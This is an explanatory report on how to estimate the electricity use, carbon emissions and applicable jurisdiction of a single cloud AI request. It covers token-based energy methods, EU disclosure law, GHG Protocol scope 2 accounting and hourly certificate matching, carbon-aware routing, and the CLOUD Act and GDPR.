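Elsworth and colleagues defend using the median because the mean is skewed by a few prompts that have very high token counts or go to models with few users, and these outliers change over time. The median reasonably describes a typical prompt. But Google's median is one model's average, so it also hides differences between short and long prompts to that model.

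Critics objected that Google compared its median with averages from earlier studies, and that it didn't say how long the prompts were. The missing prompt length matters more for the Frankfurt request, because without a token count nobody can tell whether the median prompt was more like a one-line question or a request to summarise a long document. The figure also covers only text, and *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy* notes that other tasks can require much more energy. Only Google has the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

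The measurement is now 19 months old. Energy use fell 33-fold in the year before it, so the figure may now be too high, although newer models that write long hidden reasoning could use more. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) still quoted the same study's water figure in November. Llopis-Garcia found in autumn 2026 that no major provider published the energy its models use per token.

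The newest energy figures for closed models are outside estimates. On 29 September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method that compares a closed model's observed speed with the speeds of open models on known hardware, then uses the energy measurements of the closest matches. The group's tests covered more than 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) describes the results as estimates of relative energy intensity. They are useful for comparing models because each model gets the same workload, but a model that tends to write more will use more energy in practice.

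Default assumptions also affect the estimate. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses an adjustable default PUE of 1.45, which it gives as the US average. If the group's allowances for hosts, idle capacity and overhead were applied to Google's 0.14 Wh of accelerator energy, the total would be 0.33 Wh instead of Google's 0.24 Wh.

### Estimate the energy from a bill

A customer who has only a bill can use Llopis-Garcia's method. He designed it for carbon accounting, but it calculates electricity use as an intermediate step. The customer needs the model's name, the number of tokens the model read and wrote, and the number it reread from a cache (stored results from an earlier request).

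The first step converts these counts into "effective tokens", because reading a token takes less energy than writing one:

effective tokens = (written + 0.30 × newly read + 0.05 × reread from cache) ÷ 1.339

Dividing by 1.339 avoids counting the energy for reading the prompt twice. The method uses energy data from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which divides all of a request's accelerator energy by the number of tokens written, so the benchmark figure already includes the energy for reading the prompt.

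In the second step, the customer assigns the model to a size class, using the model's size if the developer publishes it and the price tier if not. By price tier, a cheap "mini" model counts as small and a company's top model as frontier. Each class has an average accelerator energy, measured on Nvidia's H100 chips with seven small, five mid-sized and three frontier open-weight models.

The last step adds the electricity used by the rest of the data centre. Llopis-Garcia multiplies the accelerator energy by 1.50 for the host, 1.10 for idle capacity and 1.20 for PUE, a combined factor of 1.98. He chose a PUE value between the large cloud companies' published figures and the higher industry average.

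With the invented counts of 3,800 tokens read and 200 written, the Frankfurt summary comes to (200 + 0.30 × 3,800) ÷ 1.339, or about 1,000 effective tokens.

| Model class | Energy per 1,000 effective tokens | Frankfurt summary |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.072 Wh | 0.07 Wh |
| Mid-sized | 0.236 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| Frontier | 0.878 Wh | 0.88 Wh |

The choice of class changes the estimate twelvefold, far more than any disagreement about cooling. The mid-sized result matches Google's 0.24 Wh only by coincidence, since it depends on invented token counts.

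Choosing the right class still leaves considerable uncertainty, because the three frontier models ranged from 67% below their average to 55% above it. The customer also can't be sure which class a closed model belongs to. Llopis-Garcia's rule for an unidentified model is to use the frontier class and disclose that choice.

Caching and hidden reasoning can also change the estimate. If the employee asked for a second summary and the provider reused its stored results for the whole document, the mid-sized estimate would fall to about 0.07 Wh. That figure assumes a weight of 0.05 for cached tokens, which no published energy measurement supports. If the model wrote 25 times as many tokens because it reasoned first, the estimate would rise to about 1.1 Wh. API bills already include hidden reasoning tokens, so adding them to the billed token count would count them twice.

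Many office assistants charge per user and don't report token counts. For these, Llopis-Garcia supplies typical message lengths and a default of 30 messages per active user per month. The multiplier of 25 for reasoning is his own assumption, within a range of 10 to 50. If the customer knows only how much it spent, the method uses average emissions per euro for the computer-services industry and gives no electricity figure.

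#### How the method compares with other estimates

Llopis-Garcia compared his results with published per-query figures, matching their token counts where the sources gave them. For mid-sized models, the published figures were 2.4 to 7.2 times higher than his. For frontier models, they ranged from 0.65 to 1.57 times his. He found no published figure for a small model.

One likely reason for the gap is that, for each benchmark model, he used the most efficient setup that still generated at least 20 tokens a second for each user. A provider trying to cut costs would aim for that, but its chips won't always be so well used. If he averaged all the setups that met the minimum speed, his figure for mid-sized models would be 2.9 times higher, and the estimate for the Frankfurt summary would be about 0.68 Wh. He accepts that his figure for mid-sized models is more likely too low than too high.

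Google's figure is also a weak test of Llopis-Garcia's method, because he took his allowance for idle machines from Google's study. He points out that Bistline and colleagues, who published another token-based method in August 2026, derived their energy per token from Google's 0.24 Wh and then added PUE, which that figure already included. If several estimates agree, it is worth checking whether they all started from the same figure.

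Llopis-Garcia says he has not tested the method's accuracy against metered energy. He proposes running an open model on H100 machines, recording the tokens and power for each request, and comparing the readings with his predictions. This would test the accelerator estimate but wouldn't show how a commercial provider runs its service. Until someone runs this test, the method is best for finding which uses of AI consume the most energy and for comparing model classes.

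### What the law makes providers disclose

CBS News reported in August 2025 that no regulations required companies to disclose how much energy their AI tools used. EU law now requires several related disclosures, but none gives a customer the amount of energy a request used.

| EU law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Known or estimated energy consumption of the model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
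| Energy Efficiency Directive | Operators of larger data centres | Yearly electricity and efficiency figures for each site | A European database; the public sees totals |
| Revised sustainability reporting standards | Large companies that buy cloud services | Yearly emissions from those services | Readers of the company's report |

Under the AI Act, developers must document a model's energy consumption and give the documentation to the authorities on request. They may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Llopis-Garcia reads this duty as mainly about training, because the Act lists it directly after training time and computing power, but acknowledges that the text is unclear. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

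In April 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI models, and on a possible energy label. A label could help the vendor choose a model, but it would describe the model in general rather than a request of a particular length at a particular time.

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity. Operators report how much electricity a site used in total and how much its computers used, which is enough to calculate PUE. The 2024 rules that set up the European database make totals for countries and the EU public but keep figures for individual sites confidential. If the operator published the PUE of its Paris sites, the employer could use that instead of an assumed value, but would still need to know the computing energy.

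From the 2027 financial year, the revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards require large companies to report emissions from purchased cloud computing and data-centre services separately, where these are material. The buyer must find a figure even if the seller doesn't supply one. The rule covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, so it might not apply to the Frankfurt employer.

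Asking the vendor may not help either. Under EU rules that member states must put into national law by March 2027, a vendor with no more than 1,000 employees may decline requests for sustainability information beyond a fixed list. That list leaves out the vendor's supply-chain emissions, which would include those from the cloud company's electricity. The employer could still ask for the information as an ordinary commercial term in its contract.

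The cloud companies' voluntary carbon reports are too coarse to show how much electricity a single request used. Amazon's reporting console lists computing, storage and content delivery separately and groups all other services as "Other", which would include the vendor's use of Bedrock. Google lists its AI services separately, but according to Llopis-Garcia, none of the three large cloud companies breaks AI use down by model.

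### Trade secrets and the case for publishing averages

Providers have a commercial reason to keep energy figures private. Electricity is a major running cost, so a competitor that knew the energy used per token could estimate the cost of an answer and compare it with the price. It might also infer a model's size or how many requests share a batch. EU law addresses this concern through the AI Act, which protects trade secrets in documentation given to authorities, and the Energy Efficiency Directive, which exempts them from publication.

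A request's share of the energy depends on what else is in the batch, so exact readings for individual requests could reveal how busy the service is and perhaps something about other customers' use. This is a strong argument against publishing them.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for averages. A provider could publish each model's energy use per million tokens every quarter and let an auditor check the raw readings in confidence. Google has published a breakdown of its median prompt, and the French company Mistral has published a life-cycle assessment of one of its models. Competitors can estimate the average themselves from a model's public speed, as the Sustainable AI Group does. Keeping it secret therefore protects less than it seems to and leaves customers guessing.

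Elsworth and colleagues suggest that companies have also stayed silent because they have lacked an agreed method for measuring energy use. A company that counts idle machines and cooling will look worse than one that counts only accelerators. A common rule on what to count would remove that disadvantage, and regulators could set one without asking companies to reveal secrets.

Energy per million tokens would be the most useful disclosure for a request like the Frankfurt summary. It would replace the assumptions about model class, hosts, idle capacity and PUE with a measured value. Separate figures for reading and writing would be better still, because a summary involves much more reading than writing.

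### The figure for the Frankfurt request

The employer can record 0.24 Wh as an illustrative estimate for the summary of 4 December. The figure has a published boundary and is plausible for a mid-sized model, but nobody measured it for this request. The record should state that the estimate covers accelerators, hosts, idle reserve and overhead, and excludes training, networks, the laptop and the vendor's own server. It should also give the range of 0.07 to 0.88 Wh, which reflects only the choice between class averages.

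For one summary, the difference between those two numbers is less than the energy a 100-watt television uses in 30 seconds. Accuracy matters more for heavier uses. Llopis-Garcia estimates that a single model call by a coding agent, which resends a long working history each time, uses 1.15 Wh with a mid-sized model and 4.28 Wh with a frontier one. He calculates from one vendor's published costs that a developer's agent may make 3,200 to 5,300 such calls a month. That comes to about 4 to 6 kWh a month with a mid-sized model and 14 to 23 kWh with a frontier one. An employer with hundreds of developers therefore has good reason to ask its provider for a measured figure.

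## Tie the electricity to a source

The machines in Paris drew power from the French grid, along with millions of other users. All the power stations on a grid feed the same connected wires. The electrons in an alternating-current cable move back and forth 50 times a second and barely advance, so none travel from a particular reactor or wind farm to a particular chip. Grid operators can measure how much power crosses a line, but no meter can show which plant produced it.

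A statement that a computation ran on wind or coal power therefore depends on a rule for assigning generation to users. Accountants and engineers mainly use four rules, which answer different questions:

| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Location-based average | What did an average unit of electricity on this grid emit? |
| Flow tracing | What mix supplied this area, counting imports and exports? |
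| Marginal | How would total emissions change if demand here rose slightly? |
| Market-based | What generation did the buyer contract for or hold certificates for? |

### Averages and traced flows

The location-based average is the total emissions of a grid's generators divided by the electricity its users consumed in the same period. Suppose a small grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour, 60 from wind and 40 from gas. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) gives median emissions of 490 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for natural gas. If wind counts as zero, the grid's average is 40 × 490 ÷ 100, or 196 grams per kilowatt-hour.

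This figure applies to every user on the grid, so the emissions assigned to them add up to what the generators emitted. But the result depends on where the accountant draws the grid's boundary, and a simple average of local generation leaves out imported electricity.

Flow tracing corrects for imports. It assumes that power mixes evenly wherever lines meet, so every line leaving a junction carries the same mix of sources. If an area generates 80 MWh at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour and imports 20 MWh from a neighbour at 400 grams, its supply averages (80 × 20 + 20 × 400) ÷ 100, or 96 grams, almost five times the figure for its own generation. The area's exports are also counted at 96 grams.

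*Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* reports that most emerging standards favour flow-traced factors, because the data are available worldwide and outsiders can check them. One of its authors, Olivier Corradi, founded Electricity Maps, which sells such data, but the argument about checking is sound. Flow tracing still doesn't reveal where any particular power came from, because it assumes that power from different sources mixes evenly.

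### Marginal generation

An average can't show what happens when somebody adds a request, because the extra demand doesn't call on every plant equally. Nuclear stations and wind farms usually produce what they can regardless, and a plant with spare capacity, often a gas plant, covers the difference. The marginal rate is the change in total emissions divided by a small change in demand at one place:

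marginal rate = ∂E ÷ ∂L

Here E is the emissions of the whole system and L is the demand at that place. On the small grid above, if gas covers any extra demand, the marginal rate is 490 grams even though the average is 196. If wind farms are switching off turbines for lack of buyers, extra demand may cause no emissions.

Marginal rates suit decisions about when or where to run a computation, but nobody can observe them directly. An analyst has to compare the actual grid with a model of the grid without the extra demand. Emissions assigned at marginal rates also don't sum to the grid's total. Applying 490 grams per kWh to all 100 MWh on the small grid would assign 49 tonnes of CO2 to the users, when the generators emitted 19.6.

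An adjusted version adds the same correction to every location's rate so that the totals agree. If every location has the same marginal rate, the adjusted rate equals the average. If rates differ, an adjusted rate can be negative. Suppose a system averages 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, 60% of demand is in a place with a marginal rate of 490 grams, and the rest is in a place with a rate of 50. The correction is −214 grams, so the second place's adjusted rate is −164, as if a data centre there removed carbon from the air by using electricity.

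### Contracts and certificates

Market-based accounting identifies a user's electricity source by what the user bought, rather than by which generators physically supplied the power. When a wind farm generates a megawatt-hour, a registry issues one energy attribute certificate, which the owner can sell with the electricity or separately. The buyer "retires" the certificate, so nobody else can use it, and reports that megawatt-hour as wind power.

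One certificate would cover about 4.2 million requests at 0.24 Wh each. Companies don't retire certificates for single requests, so a market-based figure for one request is a share of a much larger claim. The operator also has some freedom in how it divides its certificates among its sites and customers.

Once some users have claimed clean generation, the others should use the residual mix, which is the emissions rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed. If a buyer claims 30 of the 60 MWh of wind power on the small grid, the other users share the remaining 70 MWh, which includes all the gas power, and their rate rises from 196 to 280 grams. If they keep using the grid average, they and the buyer both count some of the same wind power.

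### The Frankfurt summary under each rule

The estimate of 0.24 Wh already includes cooling and idle machines, so converting it to emissions takes one multiplication:

| Basis | Grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh | Grams for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| France, average of 2025 | 19.6 | 0.005 |
| Frankfurt, 2023 | 345 | 0.083 |
| Warsaw, older Google figure | 738 | 0.177 |
| Marginal, if a gas plant responds | 490 | 0.118 |
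| Market-based, Google's worldwide average for 2024 | 94 | 0.023 |
| Market-based, certificates for all electricity | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows show that the same summary would cause about 38 times as many emissions in Warsaw as in Paris. Bedrock's EU profile doesn't include Warsaw, but Azure's EU zone includes Poland, so a European routing rule doesn't limit a request to low-carbon grids.

Even with the location fixed in Paris, the emissions from one summary could be 0.005 grams at the grid's average rate, 0.118 grams at the marginal rate if gas plants meet the extra demand, or zero if the cloud company holds enough certificates. Each figure is defensible if the person reporting it names the rule used. For a million summaries, the totals would be about 5 kilograms, 118 kilograms and zero.

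The grid figures differ in age and method. The French one is from *GHG emissions* by RTE, the French grid operator, and covers electricity generated in France but not imports. RTE notes that French plants burned fossil fuels unusually rarely in 2025, and puts the average for the EU, Switzerland, Norway and the UK at 175 grams. The Frankfurt figure is from Green Web Foundation's *cloud_regions_metadata*, which also lists a market-based factor of zero for Google's region there. The Warsaw figure is from a table that Google had online in May 2024. It is probably too high now, since coal's share of Polish generation fell to a record low of 51% in 2025, according to Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026).

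A yearly average is also unreliable for 14:07 on a Friday in December, when France needs a lot of electricity for heating. The employer can record 0.005 grams as a location-based estimate and note the year of the emission factor. The employer can't record a market-based figure until the cloud company shows which certificates covered its electricity in Paris.

### Annual certificates and hourly matching

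Most companies calculate these figures under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for corporate emissions reports. The protocol classes emissions from purchased electricity, heat, steam and cooling as "scope 2". Emissions from the cloud company's electricity are scope 2 in its own report, and the employer's share of them belongs in scope 3, which covers emissions from a company's suppliers and customers. A change in the scope 2 rules would therefore change the figure the employer receives.

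GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the current guidance, from 2015, requires companies to report a location-based figure and, where contracts exist, also a market-based one. Certificates must match consumption in time "as close as possible", but companies commonly match them over a whole year, so a certificate for solar power generated in July can cover a computation run on a December night.

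For example, a data centre might use 10 MWh every hour of the day and buy certificates from a solar farm that generates 30 MWh an hour for eight hours. Both totals are 240 MWh a day, so matching by total counts all of the data centre's electricity as solar. Hourly matching counts only the 10 MWh it used in each of the eight sunny hours, which adds up to 80 MWh, or 33%. The surplus at noon can't cover the evening unless a battery stores it.

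Deliverability, the equivalent rule for location, requires certificates to come from a plant whose electricity could plausibly reach the user. Texas runs its own grid with only weak links to its neighbours, so a Texan wind farm can hardly supply a data centre in Virginia. Hourly matching alone would still let the data centre's operator use the wind farm's certificates.

An hourly certificate differs from an ordinary one mainly in its timestamp. Google piloted such certificates in the American Midwest with M-RETS, a non-profit that tracks certificates, and argued that ordinary ones can't show whether a battery charged with clean power. S&P Global (2026) describes Google's purchases as pioneering. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, November 2026) presents Google's work to extend the use of hourly certificates.

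In Germany, Google buys hourly matched power through the energy company ENGIE, which combines wind and solar farms with batteries and pumped storage. Global Renewables Alliance's *Google and ENGIE Advance New Model for High-impact Corporate Sourcing* projects 85% carbon-free energy for Google's German data centres and offices in 2026. If the Frankfurt summary had run on a site with the same coverage, and the other 15% had emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, its emissions would average 0.012 grams. Depending on the hour, they could range from zero with full coverage to 0.083 grams without any matched supply.

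### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The organisation behind the Protocol began revising its electricity rules in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts drafted the changes, and an independent standards board approved them for consultation in July 2025. According to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026), the board declined at the same meeting to put forward a proposal for routine marginal metrics and sent that work to a separate project on companies' climate actions.

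The proposal in GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) kept both accounting methods but tightened them. The main changes to market-based accounting were:

- **Hourly matching.** Large organisations would have to match certificates to consumption in the same hour. Companies below a size threshold could continue with annual matching.
- **Deliverability.** Certificates would have to come from generation that could plausibly reach the user.
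- **Standard supply.** New guidance would cover electricity that customers pay for through an ordinary utility tariff, including output from plants they must help fund.
- **Unclaimed electricity.** A company without certificates would use the residual mix or, if none was available, a rate for fossil fuels instead of the grid average.

Companies without hourly meters could estimate their consumption from a standard load profile, a typical pattern of use over the day. A "legacy clause" would protect existing long-term contracts. For location-based accounting, companies would have to use the most precise emissions factor that was free, public and from a credible source.

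The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The results, in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), first appeared in July. They show strong opposition to hourly matching as a requirement:

| Respondents | Ratings given | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
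| Academia and research | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| Everyone | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Companies, which would bear the cost of the rule, supplied almost half of the ratings. Among everyone else, support was about a third. Commercial interest helps explain support as well as opposition, since the data and software providers who liked the proposal most could sell the tools for complying with it. Support was also higher in Europe (30%) and Oceania (41%) than in North America (16%) and eastern Asia (15%).

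Among supporters, 96% said hourly matching would better reflect how the grid works, and 89% said it would reduce greenwashing. They also pointed out that some regulators already use hourly rules for clean hydrogen, and registries in Australia, Taiwan and the UK have made progress towards issuing hourly certificates.

Of the opponents, 87% feared that the requirement would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, and 86% cited the administrative and audit burden. Most preferred to make hourly matching optional. In many countries in Africa and Asia, utilities don't supply consistent hourly data and registries can't issue hourly certificates at scale. These are serious objections to a single worldwide rule, but they apply less to a large cloud company operating in Paris or Frankfurt. *Apple Amazon Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting* names three of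 the companies that objected, one of them a major cloud operator.

Some respondents went further and argued that finer timing can't repair market-based accounting, because nobody can trace electricity through a connected grid at any resolution. They are right about the physics, but hourly matching with deliverability can at least rule out physically impossible claims, such as solar power at midnight, without tracing electricity.

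GHG Protocol's meeting summary, *Independent Standard Board* (2026), describes a compromise the board discussed on 14 July 2026, under which two market-based metrics would have different requirements and support different claims. In an informal poll, a supermajority of members favoured developing the idea, but the board made no formal decision and left open whether companies would have to report both metrics.

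The second consultation is due between April and June 2027. It will cover a single corporate standard that the Protocol is preparing with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), planned for publication in the last quarter of 2028, according to GHG Protocol (2026). Until then the 2015 guidance applies, and a company can match certificates over a year. Companies that want to start early should report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

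Other bodies may move sooner. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported in August that the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, had made hourly matching optional for now. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported on 24 November that the SBTi's new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. A company could therefore keep its annual claim of 100% but have to publish a much lower hourly figure beside it.

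### Whether matching adds clean generation

Much of the dispute is over whether buying certificates causes anyone to build clean power stations, which tracing can't settle. When a 50-year-old hydroelectric dam sells its certificates to a cloud company, the sale changes who may claim the power but not how much the dam generates. New wind and solar farms raise a similar doubt, because in many markets they are now cheap enough that developers would build them without the extra income.

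Supporters of stricter rules hold that demand for certificates leads to new plants only if the certificates come from new plants that can deliver power to the buyer and generate it when the buyer uses it. A company that has to cover its use at night can't rely on solar farms alone, so it has a reason to pay for batteries, geothermal power or other sources that work after dark. Some supporters cited modelling by Princeton, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency.

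Opponents expect the market to grow faster if buying stays simple, because annual matching and wide geographical boundaries let more companies take part and fund more projects. Long-term contracts help developers raise finance for new wind and solar farms, but under hourly rules some buyers might give them up and buy standalone certificates for the hours they need. Several opponents cited papers by WattTime, RMI and the GHG Management Institute that discuss whether the market could shrink.

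Both groups have reason to be dissatisfied with the proposal. The modelling supports using the three conditions together, but the proposal didn't require new plants, so an operator could cover some hours with existing dams or reactors. Its limits on claiming standard supply would partly prevent this. For the other group, a company that already buys clean power under a long contract would face new costs without any assurance that emissions would fall further.

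Gavin McCormick of WattTime, quoted in Trellis, wants a "third option" that would be cheaper and do more for the climate. A company could get credit for funding solar farms on coal-heavy grids, even where it has no operations, and report the estimated emissions reduction separately. This might well cut more emissions per euro than matching hours in France. But it would not show what powered a request in Paris, and the estimate would depend on marginal emissions rates that nobody can observe.

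The case for using hourly and deliverable certificates in tracing doesn't depend on who is right about new plants. An operator that claims clean power for the hour beginning at 14:00 should be able to show that a connected plant generated it in that hour. A claim that the plant exists because of the operator's purchase needs separate evidence.

### Generators on site

Electricity used by a chip can be physically traced to its source with certainty only when the data centre has its own generators and no other supply. Some operators have come close to this arrangement because they couldn't get a large enough grid connection in time.

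xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known example. It opened in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed, and xAI brought in mobile gas turbines to make up the difference. In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power company, approved a supply of 150 megawatts. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of about 247 megawatts. The company also installed large batteries, which can store power from either source.

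An outsider who read those documents would know that Colossus could use gas turbines and grid power, but not how much of each it used in a given hour. A permit allows an operator to run turbines but doesn't record when they ran. Once a site connects both supplies to the same internal network, their electricity mixes, as electricity from different sources does on a national grid.

In a hypothetical hour, a site like this uses 200 MWh. Turbines supply 120 MWh, with emissions of 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the grid supplies 80 MWh at 350 grams. The site's average is 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a request that uses 0.24 Wh would cause emissions of 0.12 grams. If the operator declared that its customers' requests ran on grid power and its own training runs used the turbines, the figure for that request would fall to 0.084 grams. That allocation would match the physical supply only if the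 two workloads had separate supplies.

When an operator owns the turbines, their exhaust counts as its direct emissions (scope 1), not as emissions from purchased electricity (scope 2). In the invented hour, scope 2 would cover only 0.034 grams of the request's 0.12-gram total. A company that reported only scope 2 could therefore appear cleaner after replacing grid power with its own gas turbines. Tracing a request's emissions at a site with generators requires figures for both scopes.

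A direct line to a nuclear or wind power plant has the same back-up problem. A reactor has to stop for refuelling and a wind farm has calm days, so most data centres with such a line would also need the grid. Meters on both connections would show how much electricity came from each in every hour. If the plant used to supply the grid, its former customers have to get their electricity elsewhere, perhaps from gas. The data centre's operator can then truthfully say that its power came from the plant, even if total emissions rose when the data centre connected.

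### Requests that move between sites

A yearly average can describe a factory's electricity reasonably well because the factory stays on one grid. When a provider routes each AI request separately, the grid can change with each request, and the average carbon intensity of Frankfurt's grid is about 18 times that of France's.

Providers could use this mobility to reduce emissions. Topcu and colleagues built a simulator that sends requests for three open-weight models to data centres on different grids. It calculates each site's emissions by multiplying the electricity used in each interval by the grid's average rate for that interval, then adding up the results:

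emissions = Σ electricity in interval k × grid rate in interval k

Their best scheduler cut emissions by up to 60% compared with sending requests to each site in turn, and missed its response-time targets on an average of 3% of requests. It accounts for the energy shared by requests in a batch, so it avoids scattering requests across half-empty machines. A simpler method that favored low-carbon grids more strongly cut emissions by about as much, but missed the targets on up to 55% of requests because it overloaded the cleanest sites. The reductions were larger when the grids differed more and smaller when the system was busy.

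The 60% reduction is in assigned emissions, because the simulator uses average rates. The effect on the atmosphere depends on which power plants change their output. Moving a 0.24 Wh request from Warsaw to Paris saves 0.172 grams by the averages in the table. If a coal plant in Poland cuts its output and a gas plant in France raises its output, the saving is 0.079 grams. If the same coal plant on the connected European grid would cover the demand in either city, moving the request saves nothing. *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* warns that poorly coordinated shifts could raise total emissions.

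Moving requests would also make the standard load profiles in the Protocol's proposal unreliable. These profiles are based on a typical daily pattern, which works for an office that opens at nine. A data centre has no typical pattern if its demand rises whenever a scheduler sends it requests because its grid is cleaner or less busy, so a profile would assign its electricity to the wrong hours.

Metered data for each site and hour would replace most of these guesses. For each hour, the operator would need to publish the site's total electricity use, how much came from the grid and from its own generators, and the certificates it retired. The employer could then use the region and time in the CloudTrail entry to look up the hour beginning at 13:00 UTC on 4 December and apply an hourly factor for the French grid. It would still have to rely on an estimate of 0.24 Wh for the summary, because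 hourly site data doesn't show how much of a shared batch's energy each request used.

The commercial reasons for keeping energy per token private apply here too, because competitors could use hourly figures to work out how quickly a site is growing or when a large training run begins. *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* suggests combining or anonymising data and adjusting the level of detail to the purpose. An operator could protect most of this information by publishing percentages instead of quantities. If it reported that on-site generators supplied 10% of the site's electricity in a given hour, and that matched certificates covered 70%, a customer could calculate the emissions of a request without learning how much power the site used.

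## Determine which states' law applies

French law applies to the Frankfurt summary because the log entry names Paris, but other states also have a claim to jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to regulate an activity, hear disputes about it or compel someone to hand over data. A state can have that power because of where a machine is located, who owns it or whom it affects, so the laws of several states usually apply.

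### List the states, then ask three questions

The employer should first list every state with one of these links to the request:

- The machine is on its territory.
- The operator, or the operator's parent company, has its home there.
- The user is there, or somebody whose personal data the request contains.
- The contract names its law.

Some laws specify additional links that make them apply. The EU AI Act, for example, can cover a company outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU.

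For each state, the employer should then ask what that state can regulate, whom it can compel and whether it can enforce its decisions. A state may be able to regulate an activity but not enforce its decision. For example, Brazil's data-protection law may cover information that a company collected from people in Brazil, but a Brazilian regulator would struggle to collect a fine if no company in the chain has staff or assets there.

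Whether a state can enforce its law is a separate question from whether its law applies. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey could prosecute a French officer after a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, but also that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American police therefore can't search a data centre in Paris without France's permission, but an American court can order a company in Seattle to retrieve the same data and fine it if it refuses.

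The contract's choice-of-law clause matters least here. It determines which state's law governs disputes between the parties, such as who pays for an outage, but they can't use it to avoid data-protection law or a search warrant.

### The Microsoft Ireland warrant and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft gave investigators the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The judge had issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which had no provision on data stored abroad.

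The US government argued that the search would take place in the United States, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from there. Microsoft replied that the customer's privacy would be invaded in Dublin, where the emails were stored, and that the investigators should ask Ireland for help under its treaty with the United States. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016.

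That ruling made the server's location decisive, which worked badly for companies that move data automatically. If a provider splits a file among several countries and moves the pieces to balance its load, investigators might not know which government to ask. Users could also influence the location, because Microsoft chose a data centre partly by the country they entered when opening an account.

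Congress changed the rule before the Supreme Court decided the case. The CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March 2018 and is still in force, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is. Investigators obtained a new warrant under the amended law, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in April 2018.

The Act covers providers of communication services and of "remote computing", which the 1986 law defines as offering the public computer storage or processing. That definition seems to fit a cloud model service. The provider doesn't have to be American, but it must do enough business in the United States for a court there to have jurisdiction over it.

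The amount of proof investigators need depends on the type of data. To obtain the text of a document, they normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the text contains evidence of a crime. They can obtain basic account details with a subpoena, and other records with a court order that requires less proof than a warrant. A log entry like the one for the Frankfurt summary contains none of the document's text, so it would be easier to obtain than the document.

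A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act creates a procedure for this when the other country has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the UK and Australia do. In other cases, the provider can rely on comity, the principle that courts should give weight to the interests of other states.

The EU has since adopted a similar rule for its own investigators. Its e-evidence regulation of 2023, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, allows an authority in one member state to order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. A German prosecutor could use it to demand data from the cloud company's European establishment without asking where the machine was.

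Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives the US government a separate power to compel communication and computing companies to help its intelligence agencies monitor foreigners outside the country. A special court approves the programme's general rules, not each target. The 2024 renewal of section 702 ran until April 2026, and Congress was debating FISA again in May. Anyone assessing a request should check which version of the law was in force on the date of the request.

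FISA and the CLOUD Act let the United States compel disclosure. A French Senate report groups Executive Order 12333 with them, but the order authorises agencies to collect intelligence abroad themselves and doesn't compel companies to help. It still matters for tracing, because when an agency intercepts traffic, the provider receives no request to count.

### When the GDPR applies

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers processing "in the context of the activities" of a company's establishment in the EU, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. The Frankfurt employer is established in Germany, so the GDPR would apply to its use of the document even if the model ran in Virginia or Tokyo.

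The Court of Justice read those words broadly in *Google Spain* (2014), a case under the earlier directive. A Spanish man wanted Google to remove search results about his old debts. Google said its American company ran the search engine and its Spanish office only sold advertising. The court held that the two activities were inseparable because the advertising paid for the search engine.

The GDPR also covers a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Coverage depends on where those people are, not on their nationality. An American tourist in Frankfurt can have GDPR rights that a German living in New York lacks against the same company.

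The employer's main duties therefore don't change when a request runs in another country, but the employer may also have to meet the GDPR's rules on transfers. Those rules apply when a company covered by the regulation makes personal data available to another company outside the European Economic Area.

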